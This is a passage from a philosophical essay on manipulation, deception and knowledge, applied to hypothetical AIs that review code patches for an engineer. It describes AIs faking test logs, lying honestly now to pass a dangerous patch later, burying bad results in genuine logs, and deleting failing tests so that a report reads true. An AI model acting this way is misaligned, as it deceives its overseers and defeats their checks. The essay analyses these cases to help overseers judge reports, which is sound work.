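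An AI that reported honestly on easy patches in order to get a dangerous one through later would be doing the same thing as the person in "Trust Me". Each report would be accurate, so an evaluator who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The conditional liar is a less clear case because its honesty today isn't for the sake of a later lie.

These cases may make the concept of manipulation too broad. Klenk considers a principle that one might draw from them, that you manipulate someone whenever you don't care whether the change you want is reasonable for them. He replies that an accurate poster about a new drug isn't manipulative just because the marketer who put it up doesn't care about the aims of everyone who walks past. Similarly, if developers reward an AI assistant for answers that people approve of, it may learn to give true reasons partly because they win approval. If that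 were enough for manipulation, many accurate reports would count as manipulative.

This worry is less serious for "Trust Me" than for "Global Warming". The honesty in "Trust Me" is a step in a plan to deceive, whereas the candidate in "Global Warming" is doing roughly what many politicians do when they put together a platform.

### Causing false beliefs without deceiving

Philosophers often distinguish deception from manipulation by saying that deceivers intentionally cause false beliefs. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that this doesn't separate them, because manipulators can do it too. In two examples, sellers cause false beliefs without saying anything false. A drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers wrongly conclude that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. In the second example,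 one shop announces a 3% surcharge for paying by credit card, while the shop next door describes the same policy as a discount for cash. Most people wrongly conclude that the second shop is cheaper.

Cohen distinguishes the content of a judgment from its form. Deceivers give false information to someone whose judgment is otherwise working normally, and the falsehood itself has to convince that person. Manipulators who mislead people interfere with how those people judge, for instance by overloading their judgment or triggering a known bias.

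This has a surprising consequence for the patch review. The engineer reasons perfectly well about the fake logs, so on Cohen's distinction faking them looks like deception about the tests and not obviously like manipulation. An AI that attached ten thousand pages of genuine logs to hide one bad result would be a better example of a manipulator. (In 2017 Cohen still leaned towards treating deception as a kind of manipulation, in which case the fake logs would be both.)

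Cohen also thinks that some deliberate falsehoods aren't deceptive. Suppose a man has lived through events so improbable that nobody would believe an accurate account, so he changes a few details to make people believe the overall story, which is true. Cohen says this isn't deception if the accurate details would have left the man's listeners with a false belief about the overall story, and if they care about that story and not the details.

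The well-informed distorter might claim the same excuse, since it uses false details to convince the engineer of something true. It may well fail the first condition, because the real evidence also supported the verdict and might have been enough to convince the engineer. It clearly fails the second, because an overseer who reads test logs uses them to check the verdict, so the details matter.

Even an outright lie may not be manipulative. In a case from *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, a grumpy man falsely tells a passer-by that he has no idea where a street leads, to avoid a conversation. Cohen denies that this is manipulation, because the man gives no thought to how the passer-by's mind works and has no plan to use them. The indifferent reporter's stock line somewhat resembles this lie. The well-informed distorter is more like a typical manipulator, because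 it has worked out which logs the engineer will find convincing.

### What has to succeed

You can't deceive someone who isn't taken in, but it is less clear whether manipulation also has to succeed. Susser and his co-authors say that you have manipulated someone only if they are unaware of what you are doing. Klenk objects that a car salesman's pitch would then not count as manipulation if the customer happened to spot the trick by luck. He separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and defines only the first. Noggle also defines manipulation by the attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

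The same distinction fits the patch case. The AI acts manipulatively when it sends the fake logs, whatever the engineer does with them, but whether it has manipulated the engineer depends on what happens next. If the engineer believes the logs but a manager cancels the release, it would be natural to say that the AI manipulated the engineer, but not that it manipulated them into installing the patch.

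Suppose the engineer distrusts the logs, runs their own tests and installs the patch because those tests pass. The AI gets the belief and conduct it wanted, but it hasn't manipulated the engineer, because its faulty influence didn't produce them. Manipulation requires that influence to change what the engineer believes or does, so a failed attempt doesn't count either. This requirement can be met even if the engineer's new belief is true.

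### Systems without clear intentions

Noggle requires an intention to lead someone astray, and Cohen requires at least an intention to influence them. Some AI systems may have neither. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four things that a definition of manipulation might include. In the paper, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would increase its reward in training, and it can have an incentive to manipulate people without ever acting on it.

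Intent in this sense is hard to measure. Some formal definitions refer to the system's own model of the world and its goals, which evaluators often can't determine for a language model. A more practical sign is whether the system changes its behaviour when the effects of that behaviour change. If an AI stops faking logs once it learns that nobody reads them, it was probably faking them to persuade someone.

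The indifferent reporter is the version most likely to lack the relevant intention. If the AI repeats its stock line because training rewarded it, the line's influence on engineers is not accidental, even if the AI has no plan. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking for non-accidental influence, intentional or not, so that recommender systems and generative AI can qualify. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which pursues its goal regardless of whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch. But if the AI is only copying a phrase that programmers tend to write, its influence on the engineer is accidental, and even the indifference account doesn't apply.

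Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, the feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation often matters more than whether the influence is manipulation. For the patch review, though, several of the accounts agree about the mistaken deceiver and the well-informed distorter. The table assumes that the engineer reads and believes the report.

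| Account | Mistaken deceiver | Indifferent reporter | Well-informed distorter | Conditional liar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassing reason entirely | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Only if it intends to influence the engineer | Yes | No |
| Subverting reason, including acting for the wrong reason | Yes | Only if it intends the interference | Yes | No |
| Trickery, by the manipulator's standard | Yes, about the patch and the logs | No, unless trickery includes bullshit | Yes, about the logs | No |
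| Trickery, by an objective standard | Yes, about the logs | Only if it is trying to make the engineer believe in the tests | Yes, about the logs | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes, unless its influence is accidental | Yes | Probably |

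## Luck, sensitivity and safety in the overseer's belief

Whether an AI deceives or manipulates an engineer is a separate question from whether the engineer ends up knowing the truth. In all four versions of the patch review, the engineer's belief about the patch is true. But people can believe something true by luck, and most philosophers deny that this is knowledge.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Someone with no reason to doubt a clock sees that it reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Their belief is true and they have a good reason for it, yet they don't know that it is noon.

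Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, meaning a true belief that the person has good reason to hold. Gettier (1963) argued against this definition in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. He has good reason for his belief, but it is true because of coins he has never counted.

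An engineer who reads the mistaken deceiver's report is in much the same position as Smith. They read about passing tests that were never run and conclude that the patch is safe. It is safe, but for reasons unrelated to those tests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* discusses an early repair, which adds that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. An engineer who relied on fake logs could then never know that the patch was safe. The repair would therefore treat the well-informed distorter exactly like the mistaken deceiver, and it doesn't solve Gettier's problem either. For example, James sees a robot dog in a field that looks exactly like a real one, and he believes that there is a dog in the field. He is right only because a real dog happens to be hidden nearby, yet he hasn't inferred his belief from a falsehood, because he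 formed it directly from what he saw.

### Lucky truths and lucky evidence

Some luck doesn't prevent knowledge. In *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, Pritchard (2015) distinguishes veritic luck (luck in whether a belief is true) from evidential luck (luck in having the evidence for it). In *Engineered knowledge, fragility and virtue epistemology*, O’Brien gives the example of someone who is lucky enough to see a badger and so knows that it lives there.

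If a colleague emails the real test logs to the engineer by mistake, the engineer is lucky in the same harmless way. But the mistaken deceiver's fake logs would have looked just as good if the patch had been dangerous, so an engineer who relies on them is right only by luck.

Pritchard explains luck using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. A world where you drank tea this morning instead of coffee, and almost everything else is the same, is closer to the actual world than one where the dinosaurs never died out, because less would have to change. Possible worlds are a way of keeping track of what could have happened and how easily, and you needn't think they exist. Pritchard counts an event as lucky if it happens but fails to happen in a wide range of close worlds with the same relevant starting conditions. A belief is true by veritic luck if the same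 way of forming beliefs leads to error in a wide range of close worlds.

Luck of this kind comes in degrees. You are luckier if a sniper's bullet misses you by inches than by a yard, because less would have had to change for it to hit you. Similarly, an engineer who relied on fake logs would be very lucky if the programmer had fixed a serious flaw a minute before submitting the patch.

Veritic luck can arise in two ways. A farmer mistakes a hairy dog for a sheep and believes there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. Pritchard calls this intervening luck, because something comes between the farmer and the fact. He contrasts it with environmental luck, as when someone looks at a real barn in an area full of barn façades, which look like barns from the road. Nothing comes between this person and the barn, but they could easily have been looking at a façade. People are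 less confident that environmental luck prevents knowledge.

The mistaken deceiver's fake logs are like the hairy dog. The conditional liar's case is more like the barn case, because the engineer reads real logs from a source that would have faked them if the patch had been bad.

### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick tried to rule out lucky beliefs with a condition now called sensitivity, and Ernest Sosa later proposed safety as a replacement. Let *p* be the target proposition and B(*p*) mean that the person believes it. ¬X means "not X", and X □→ Y means "if X were true, Y would be true".

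- Sensitivity is ¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*). If *p* were false, the person would not believe it. To check, go to the closest world in which *p* is false and see whether the person believes *p* there.
- Safety is B(*p*) □→ *p*. The person would not believe *p* without its being true. To check, look at all the close worlds in which the person believes *p* and see whether *p* is true in every one.

Both conditions hold fixed the method by which the person forms the belief.

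The two formulas aren't equivalent, though they look it. "If A then B" normally means the same as "if not B then not A", but this fails for claims about what would have happened. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of Boris and Olga, who were invited to a party. Olga went, and would still have gone if Boris had. Boris stayed away only to avoid her, so it doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed at home, Boris would have too.

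In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) discusses a case in which Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise building and a few minutes later believes that it has reached the basement. It has, and the chute works well. His belief is insensitive, because if the bag had stuck on the third floor, he would still have believed it was in the basement. But it is safe, because the bag couldn't easily have stuck. Most people think Ernie knows where his rubbish is, which favours safety over sensitivity as a condition for knowledge. If the bag had narrowly missed a snag in the chute, his belief would not be safe, and it would no longer seem right to say that he knows.

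Beliefs can also be sensitive without being safe. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to be right today. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But that belief isn't safe, because in other close worlds she reads the thermometer and gets a wrong answer.

Safety's three best-known defenders state it differently:

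- Sosa allows no close world in which the person believes *p* on the same basis and *p* is false. (He has since moved to a theory based on intellectual skill.)
- Pritchard requires the belief to stay true in all the very closest worlds where the person forms it in the same way, and in most of the other close ones.
- Timothy Williamson requires that the person could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, which can include similar beliefs held on similar grounds.

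### Applying the conditions to the patch

The table assumes that the programmer could easily have left a dangerous flaw in the patch, and that the engineer's method is to read this AI's report and believe its verdict.

| Version | Is the belief sensitive? | Is it safe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken deceiver | No | No |
| Indifferent reporter | No | No |
| Well-informed distorter | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional liar | No | No |

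If the patch had been flawed, only the well-informed distorter would have reported the flaw. The engineer then wouldn't have believed the patch was safe, so the belief is sensitive. If the AI reviews code well enough that it couldn't easily have missed a flaw, the belief is also safe.

The fake logs don't make the engineer's belief any less sensitive. A smoke alarm with a forged safety certificate still goes off when there is smoke, so your belief that there is no fire is sensitive even if the certificate is your only reason for trusting the alarm. Whoever forged it has still treated you badly. Sensitivity and safety describe how the engineer's belief is connected to the patch, so an evaluator who finds both can't infer that the AI behaved honestly. The evaluator also can't infer dishonesty if both are missing, because an honest AI that was bad at finding flaws would leave the engineer with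 a belief that was neither sensitive nor safe.

The forgery might still keep the engineer from meeting another of Nozick's conditions for knowledge. According to Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020), he also required that if *p* were true, the person would believe it. Suppose the fake logs contain an impossible date that the engineer could easily have noticed. In close worlds where they notice it, the patch is just as safe, but they stop trusting the AI and reject the patch. The engineer then fails this condition because of the forgery. A more careful forger would avoid the problem, and an engineer who finds the real logs unconvincing might even be more likely to believe the truth with the fake ones.

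The engineer's belief that the patch is safe is sensitive, but their belief that the AI isn't covering up a dangerous patch is not. If the AI were covering one up, the engineer would still read "safe" and believe that there was no cover-up. So if knowledge requires sensitivity, the engineer can know that the patch is safe without knowing that it isn't a dangerous patch with a cover-up, even though the first obviously implies the second. Keith DeRose calls such results "abominable conjunctions", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as the main reason most epistemologists reject sensitivity. Melchior (2021) lists two other major problems for sensitivity: inductive cases such as Ernie's, and knowledge about whether one's own beliefs are true.

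Safety avoids the abominable result as long as the AI couldn't easily have covered up a flaw. Still, the result seems less abominable in oversight than elsewhere, because reading an AI's report can be a decent way to find out about a patch even if it's a hopeless way to find out whether the AI would lie.

If the company's programmers are so careful that a dangerous patch could not easily have reached the reviewer, an engineer who relies on the indifferent reporter has a safe belief, because the patch is safe in every close world. The belief is still insensitive, because the reporter would have given the same stock line about a dangerous patch. The belief's safety is odd because it comes entirely from the programmers' care, and the engineer would have been just as secure with no report.

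In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2017) argues that epistemologists have confused two kinds of safety. A belief is safely true if it stays true in close worlds, while a person is safe from error if they can get the right answer to a question, whatever that answer is. He thinks only safety from error matters to someone who wants the truth, and that it is a kind of sensitivity. This fits the engineer's case well, because they asked whether the patch was safe and the indifferent reporter could give them only one of the two answers.

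### The grandmother and the conditional liar

*On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* (Zhao, 2025) sets out a problem that Nozick noticed with the simple version of sensitivity. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill or dead, her family would have told her that he was well, to spare her. She clearly knows that he is well, but she would have believed it even if he weren't.

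The usual answer is to hold her method fixed. She formed her belief by looking at him, whereas in the other case she would have formed it by listening to her family. If he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have seen that he was ill, so her belief is sensitive after all.

Like the grandmother's family, the conditional liar would have lied only if the news had been bad. Whether the engineer's belief is sensitive depends on how one describes their method.

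If the method is reading genuine test logs, the belief is sensitive, because the logs for a dangerous patch would have shown failures and the engineer would have noticed them. The belief is insensitive if the method is reading whatever logs this AI supplies, as assumed in the table, because the AI would have supplied convincing fakes for a dangerous patch.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick held that two methods differ only if the person using them can tell the difference, which helps to choose between these descriptions. The grandmother can tell seeing her grandson from hearing about him, so these are different methods. The engineer can't tell genuine logs from good forgeries, so by this rule they use the same method in both cases, and their belief is insensitive.

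Pritchard and Williamson reject the rule. Pritchard points out that people are often wrong about which method they are using. Williamson goes further and counts drinking pure water and drinking water with an undetectable toxin as different grounds for believing that your water is pure. He would presumably count real and fake logs as different grounds too. The engineer's belief could then be safe even though the conditional liar was ready to fake logs.

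The broader description seems better for deciding whether to rely on an AI. An overseer has to decide what to do with the next report before knowing whether its logs are real, and can act only on differences they can detect. The narrower description has some appeal for judging what the engineer knows today, because genuine logs are good evidence no matter who attached them.

Even once the method is settled, there are two ways to build it into the definition. Zhao separates them:

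- Find the closest world in which *p* is false and the person uses the same method. The belief is sensitive if the person doesn't believe *p* there.
- Find the closest world in which *p* is false, whatever method the person uses there. The belief is sensitive if the person doesn't believe *p* by the original method.

Both give the right answer about the grandmother, but Zhao changes the case so that her eyesight is too bad to tell a well person from an ill one, and she is right only by luck. Yet her belief still counts as sensitive if we don't hold her method fixed in the world where her grandson is ill, because there she would have relied on her family instead of her eyes.

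The same thing can happen with an engineer who can't read test logs and takes every log for a pass. Suppose we describe their method as reading genuine logs. If the patch had been dangerous, the conditional liar would have sent fake logs, so the engineer wouldn't have been using that method. Their belief would then count as sensitive because the AI was willing to lie to them, which can't be right.

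Holding the method fixed avoids this, but it gives the wrong answer about Ernie. If he must have dropped the bag in the chute, the bag can be missing from the basement only because it got stuck, and he would still believe it had arrived, so his belief counts as insensitive. If his method can vary, the closest world where the bag is missing may be one where he got distracted and never dropped it, and his belief then counts as sensitive. Zhao concludes that neither definition handles every case.

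### When the AI changes the facts

A belief can be free of veritic luck and still seem not to be knowledge. In a case from Pritchard, Temp checks the temperature of a room with a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its readings fluctuate at random. But a helper hidden in the room controls the heating and makes the temperature match the reading whenever Temp looks. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are therefore always true, and couldn't easily have been false.

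Pritchard denies that Temp knows the temperature. Temp's belief ought to depend on the temperature, but the temperature depends on what he is going to believe. Conditions about possible worlds cannot distinguish these two directions of dependence, since they concern only whether beliefs and facts match. Pritchard therefore also requires that the person's success be due in significant part to their own cognitive ability.

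An AI that can edit code could act as the hidden helper. Suppose it reports that a patch is safe without looking at it, then rewrites the patch until the report is true. If it is very good at repairs, the engineer's belief is safe. The belief isn't sensitive, because the engineer had already read the report and would still believe it if the repair had failed. Unlike the well-informed distorter, whose verdict depends on the patch, this AI changes the patch to fit its verdict.

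The repair at least leaves the company with good code. It would be worse if the AI reported that every test in the project passed and then deleted the ones that failed. The deletion would make the report true, but the engineer would have learned nothing about the patch.

Piller thinks that changing the world to fit a belief is cheating. If you believe that someone in your department owns a Ford, you can make your belief true by buying one, but you won't have found out anything about your colleagues. Pritchard denies that Temp has knowledge, but Hudson (2014), in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, argues, as Christoph Kelp does, that Pritchard's own theory implies that Temp has it. Hudson thinks Pritchard needs a further, controversial requirement to avoid this.

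The order of events may matter more to an evaluator than the verdict on Temp. If the command log shows that the AI wrote "safe" before it opened the patch, the AI didn't reach that verdict by reviewing the patch, even if it later made the verdict true.

### Necessary truths and particular patches

Some propositions could not have been false. In another of Pritchard's cases, Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a calculator and believes the answer is 156. The calculator is broken and produces numbers at random. Mathema doesn't know the answer, but 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, so her belief could not be false. Nozick accepted that sensitivity could not apply to such truths. Sosa's version of safety does apply, but every belief in a necessary truth meets it automatically.

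Pritchard solves this by counting other false beliefs that the person could easily have formed in the same way. The calculator could easily have displayed 158, and Mathema would have believed that. Her belief that the answer is 156 is therefore unsafe, although it could not itself have been false.

This problem affects patches more than one might expect. If "this patch" refers to particular lines of code running on a particular system, those lines either contain a dangerous flaw or don't, and it is hard to see how they could have been safe on one occasion and dangerous on another. If the programmer had made a mistake, the result would have been a different patch. Jones's belief about the real barn raises the same difficulty. When he thinks "that is a barn", the building he means could not have been a façade, although he could easily have pointed at a façade and thought the same words.

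One way round this is to take the target proposition to be about whatever patch the programmer submitted, which could have contained a flaw. Another, following Pritchard, is to ask whether reading this AI's reports could easily have led the engineer to a false belief about some other patch. Either way, checking the AI's report on a single patch can't show whether the engineer's belief is safe.

However, counting other beliefs can make the engineer's belief about the patch unsafe. The engineer who reads the well-informed distorter's report believes that the patch is safe and that the tests passed. The second belief is false in the actual world, which is as close as a world can be. If both beliefs come from one method, believing what the AI reports, that method has already led to an error, so the belief about the patch is unsafe. This problem does not arise in the table, which includes only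 the AI's verdicts. That restriction seems reasonable if the engineer wants to know how far to trust the verdicts, but an engineer who reuses the test results next week is relying on the broader method.

### Which worlds are close

Nobody has given a precise rule for how close a possible world must be to count against a belief's safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Juan Comesaña's example of a Halloween party. Judy gives every guest correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the host will move the party somewhere else. One guest almost comes dressed as Michael, which would have left him with a false belief about where the party was, but he chooses another costume and gets correct directions. Comesaña thinks that the guest knows where the party is although his belief is unsafe. A defender of safety can reply that the world with the Michael costume isn't close enough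 to count, but should then explain what "close enough" means.

Williamson doesn't think such a rule is possible. On his view, one may have to decide whether someone knows something before deciding whether their belief is safe. That may be fine for a philosopher describing the structure of knowledge, but it gives an evaluator nothing to measure.

In the patch review, how close a dangerous version is depends heavily on the patch. It may be far away if the patch corrects a spelling mistake on a help page, but it is probably close if the patch rewrites the login system. If it is far away in the spelling case and we count only that patch, the engineer's belief is safe even if the report came from the mistaken deceiver. But one could also count tomorrow's login patch as a close case for today's spelling correction, since the engineer will read both reports the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia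 of Philosophy suggests a similar reading of Russell's clock, where the relevant errors come from looking at it slightly earlier or later.

An evaluator has to choose and state a range of patches, and the choice will affect any estimate of sensitivity or safety made from data. Closeness is also disputed when someone learns a truth from a lie, as O'Brien discusses in connection with Iago's lie to Othello about a handkerchief.

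### Closeness and probability

An improbable event can still be a close possibility, in that little about the world would have to change for it to happen. Pritchard compares a lottery ticket with a bet, at roughly the same odds, that he will win the 100 metres at the next Olympics. The ticket would win if a few coloured balls fell differently, but a great deal about the world would have to change for him to win the race, so his victory is a much more remote possibility.

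This is meant to explain why Lottie, who has a ticket in a fair lottery, doesn't know that it has lost just by thinking about the odds. She could easily have held the winning ticket and believed the same thing. But she can know it has lost by reading the results in a reliable newspaper, although Pritchard thinks she is more likely to be wrong that way, because newspapers contain misprints. The comparison is less striking than it looks, because a misprint would make her belief false only if she also held the winning ticket, and the two together are less likely than a win.

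Judging oversight by how close error is can give strange results. Suppose an AI reviews patches honestly unless a random number it draws is one particular value out of ten million, in which case it calls the patch safe regardless. A different draw is all it would take to make an honest report worthless, so if dangerous patches are common, error is close in Pritchard's sense. Yet no human reviewer has an error rate anywhere near as low as one in ten million. An engineer deciding whether to install a patch should surely care more about the probability of error than about its closeness.

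The two also behave differently when there are many patches. Suppose a release contains 500 patches, each with an independent 0.2% chance of a dangerous flaw. The chance that all 500 are safe is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. An engineer could be very confident about each patch and still expect a flaw somewhere in the release.

Williamson thinks that safety means no risk of error in close cases, rather than a small one. Small risks add up to large ones, but if you are at no risk of being shot by any particular person, you are at no risk of being shot by anyone. If each of the engineer's 500 beliefs is safe, and the engineer bases a belief about the whole release on them, that belief is safe too. The engineer might then count as knowing that the release was safe even though the chance that it was safe was only 37%. Williamson accepts that knowledge and probability can diverge sharply, but a company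 deciding whether to ship the release would want to know that probability.

### Knowledge without safety

Some philosophers think safety isn't necessary for knowledge. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine someone drinking a glass of pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery. If that person had lost, they would have put a tasteless toxin in the glass. The drinker believes the water is pure, and seems to know it, but could easily have been wrong.

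Kelp's example, which Pritchard discusses alongside this one, matches the conditional liar almost exactly. A demon wants Chris to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs, whether or not this is true, and is ready to tamper with the clock. But Chris happens to come down at 8:22 and reads the right time from an accurate clock, so the demon does nothing. The conditional liar also has no need to do anything when the patch is safe.

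People who define knowledge as success through one's own ability can say that Chris knows the time, because he read a working clock correctly. Pritchard agrees that Chris achieved something, since nobody interfered with him, but denies that he knows the time. He argues that a clock that would have shown 8:22 whenever Chris came down is effectively a stopped clock. An engineer whose reviewer is a conditional liar is in the same position, since the reviewer would have reported "safe" whatever the state of the patch.

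Pritchard's view seems right for an overseer. The engineer may deserve credit for reading the logs correctly, but they asked for a review to find out whether anything was wrong, and this AI would never have told them if something was.

Pritchard also argues that even safety and a real achievement may not be enough for knowledge. In a variation on the demon case, the clock is right only because of an unlikely event Chris knows nothing about, but the demon wants Chris to have a true belief and would have corrected the clock if it had been wrong. Chris reads the clock correctly and could not easily have gone wrong. Pritchard still thinks Chris doesn't know the time, because the safety of his belief is due to the demon and not to Chris.

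An AI company could easily create a similar case. Suppose a monitor that the engineer has never heard of checks every set of logs the conditional liar attaches, and would replace any fakes with the real results before the engineer saw them. Today's logs are real, so the monitor changes nothing. On Pritchard's view, the engineer probably doesn't know that the patch is safe. That seems too strict, because people in large organisations constantly depend on safeguards they know nothing about.

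## Whether an overseer can learn from a dishonest or indifferent source

An engineer who accepts an AI's verdict on a patch is relying on testimony, which in philosophy means anything one person tells another. People get most of their knowledge of history, science and geography this way, usually from someone who knows the answer and wants to share it. The mistaken deceiver and the indifferent reporter don't know that the patch is safe, and the conditional liar shares what it knows only when the news is good. The well-informed distorter wants to share what it knows but uses fake logs to do so.

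### Knowledge passed from speaker to hearer

On a traditional view, testimony can only pass on knowledge that somebody already has. Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, sets out a strict version, on which a hearer can know something through a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. One counterexample would refute this. A speaker's knowledge doesn't guarantee the hearer's, since the hearer may misunderstand the speaker or have good reason to doubt them. A looser version requires only that someone earlier in the chain knew, so a hearer could learn from a doctor's message passed on by an assistant who has no opinion about it.

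*Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* (Horvath 2008) illustrates the idea with a country where everyone is blind and tells everyone else practically everything they know. However much they talk, they will never learn that blood is red, because none of them has ever seen it. The view also seems to deal with luck, because if the speaker knows, the hearer's true belief goes back to someone who wasn't right by accident.

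Knowledge requires belief, so on the strict version the engineer can't learn that the patch is safe from the mistaken deceiver, which believes the opposite, or from the indifferent reporter, which believes nothing either way. The other two AIs know that the patch is safe, so the strict version leaves open whether the engineer can learn it from them.

### The creationist teacher and the consistent liar

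Jennifer Lackey argues that people can learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it. In her best-known example, a school board requires a creationist biology teacher to cover evolution. She uses reliable sources to write reliable lecture notes and teaches from them, and her pupils believe what she says. The teacher doesn't know that the theory is true, because she doesn't believe it, but Lackey thinks her pupils come to know it.

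Her second example is a woman with two defects that cancel out. The woman mistakes every zebra she sees for an elephant, and she has a pathological urge to tell people that these supposed elephants are zebras. Her other mistakes and lies match in the same way, so what she says about animals is reliably true although she doesn't believe it. Lackey thinks you could learn from this consistent liar that there is a zebra nearby.

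Horvath reports Lackey's conclusion that testimonial knowledge comes primarily from speakers' statements, not their beliefs. Whether a listener gains such knowledge depends on whether the statement is reliably connected to the facts.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists three ways to resist such examples: deny that the hearer knows, argue that the speaker does know, or deny that the hearer is relying on that speaker's testimony. Robert Audi doubts that the pupils know, because they are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it. One could also say that the school board is the real source and the teacher only passes on what it says. One might think that nobody could learn from the consistent liar without first finding out that her errors cancel out.

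For oversight, it doesn't much matter whether the teacher or the board gets the credit. The pupils can learn from the lesson because it would have been accurate whatever the teacher thought of it. An AI could be in the teacher's position. Suppose a company requires it to call a patch safe whenever a trusted set of tests passes, and the AI wrongly believes that the tests are broken and the patch is dangerous. It follows the rule and reports "safe". The AI might fail an honesty test that compares its statements with its beliefs, but the engineer can still learn from its report.

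The mistaken deceiver looks more like the consistent liar, since its lie also reverses a mistake, but it does so only in this case. It wanted the patch accepted, so it would have said "safe" after a correct review too. If an AI instead misjudged every patch and lied about every one, all its verdicts would be true, and on Lackey's view an engineer could learn from them.

Yu thinks a third example of Lackey's, the persistent believer, is more convincing than either of these. A woman's senses work well, but she has evidence that they are badly unreliable, which she ignores. The evidence may prevent her from knowing what she sees, but it is less clear why it should stop someone who has never come across it from learning from what she says. Defenders of the traditional view can reply that if she shouldn't trust her senses, she shouldn't tell people what she sees either.

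Horvath's compromise requires that someone in the chain had access to a reliable source other than testimony, whether or not they believed it. This accommodates Lackey's examples and still explains why the blind never learn the colour of blood. It also excludes the indifferent reporter, which never looked at the patch. Horvath then finds an exception. Peter, who is otherwise a perfect informant, has no evidence about sound waves, but a freak cosmic event makes him say aloud that sound waves of certain frequencies occur, and saying it makes it true. The exception doesn't cover the indifferent reporter, because writing that the tests passed doesn't make them pass.

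### Safe beliefs from unsafe testimony

Sanford Goldberg holds that even if an informant could easily have told you something false, it doesn't follow that your belief could easily have been false too. In *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony*, Madison traces the dispute that followed. The dispute uses Charlie Pelling's definition of safe testimony, under which what a speaker says is safe if there is no close possibility in which they say it on the same basis and it is false.

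In Goldberg's first case, Frank throws away any leftover milk at dawn but keeps the empty carton in the fridge until noon. Today he forgot to throw the milk away. His sister Mary sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. She is right, but on most mornings she would have been wrong. Frank overhears her, and if the carton had been empty, he would have corrected her at once. Goldberg concludes that Mary's testimony is unsafe but Sonny's belief is safe.

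Lackey replies that Sonny never has a safe belief that rests on unsafe testimony alone. When he first believes his mother, Mary, Frank has not had time to speak, so the belief is no safer than her testimony. A few seconds later, Frank's silence has made the belief safe, but by then it depends on Frank as well as Mary. Pelling agrees, and Madison adds that Frank's presence protects Mary's statement as much as it protects Sonny's belief, because she would have taken back a false statement immediately.

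In Goldberg's second case, Ralph supports the New York Yankees. When the newspaper says they have won, he believes it. When it says they have lost, he can't accept it and still tells people they won, but less confidently. Joan knows this about him and believes him only when he sounds sure. Today the Yankees have won, and he confidently tells her so. Goldberg thinks Ralph's testimony is unsafe, because the team could easily have lost and he would still have said they won, while Joan's belief is safe. Pelling and Madison answer that Ralph's statement is safe given its basis, since today he is relying on a careful newspaper. Madison also points out that Joan is relying on his tone of voice as well as his word.

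Like the conditional liar, Ralph gives the same good news whether or not it is true, but his voice reveals when he is lying. An engineer would be in Joan's position if the test server signed genuine logs in a way the AI couldn't forge. Madison gives a more extreme example, in which a pathological liar knows where a killer is holding his victims. The liar's pulse quickens when, and only when, he tells the truth. Although his word alone is worthless, an FBI profiler who has noticed this pattern can learn from him where a victim is.

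Pelling thinks Goldberg's examples fail but his conclusion is right, and offers a new case. Fred, a farmer, worries constantly about trespassers. He hears a rustle in the bushes, decides that it must be Randy and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land". There are many wild animals about, so Fred could easily have been wrong, but it is Randy. Fred's land extends much further than his voice carries, so anyone who can hear him must be on it. Randy's belief that he is trespassing is therefore safe, and Fred's shout seems to be his only basis for it.

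Madison replies that Randy isn't relying on testimony alone, since his belief is safe only because of where the two men are and how loudly Fred shouts. If Fred had shouted the same words near his boundary, Randy could have heard them from the road. Madison accepts the objection that the basis of a belief can't include everything that stays fixed in close worlds, such as events 5,000 years ago, but says that those events contribute nothing to the standing of Randy's belief, whereas the two men's positions do.

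Madison concludes that unsafe testimony by itself can't give anyone a safe belief. But by the same standard safe testimony can't either, because no statement can guarantee the circumstances in which someone hears it. Madison accepts that knowledge based on testimony alone may not exist, and recommends counting a belief as testimonial if it rests partly on testimony.

The dispute is still useful to an overseer because it draws attention to whatever else keeps a belief safe. An engineer who reads the indifferent reporter's stock line needs someone like Frank, perhaps a colleague who has tested the patch and would object if the report were wrong.

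### True answers from people who might have lied

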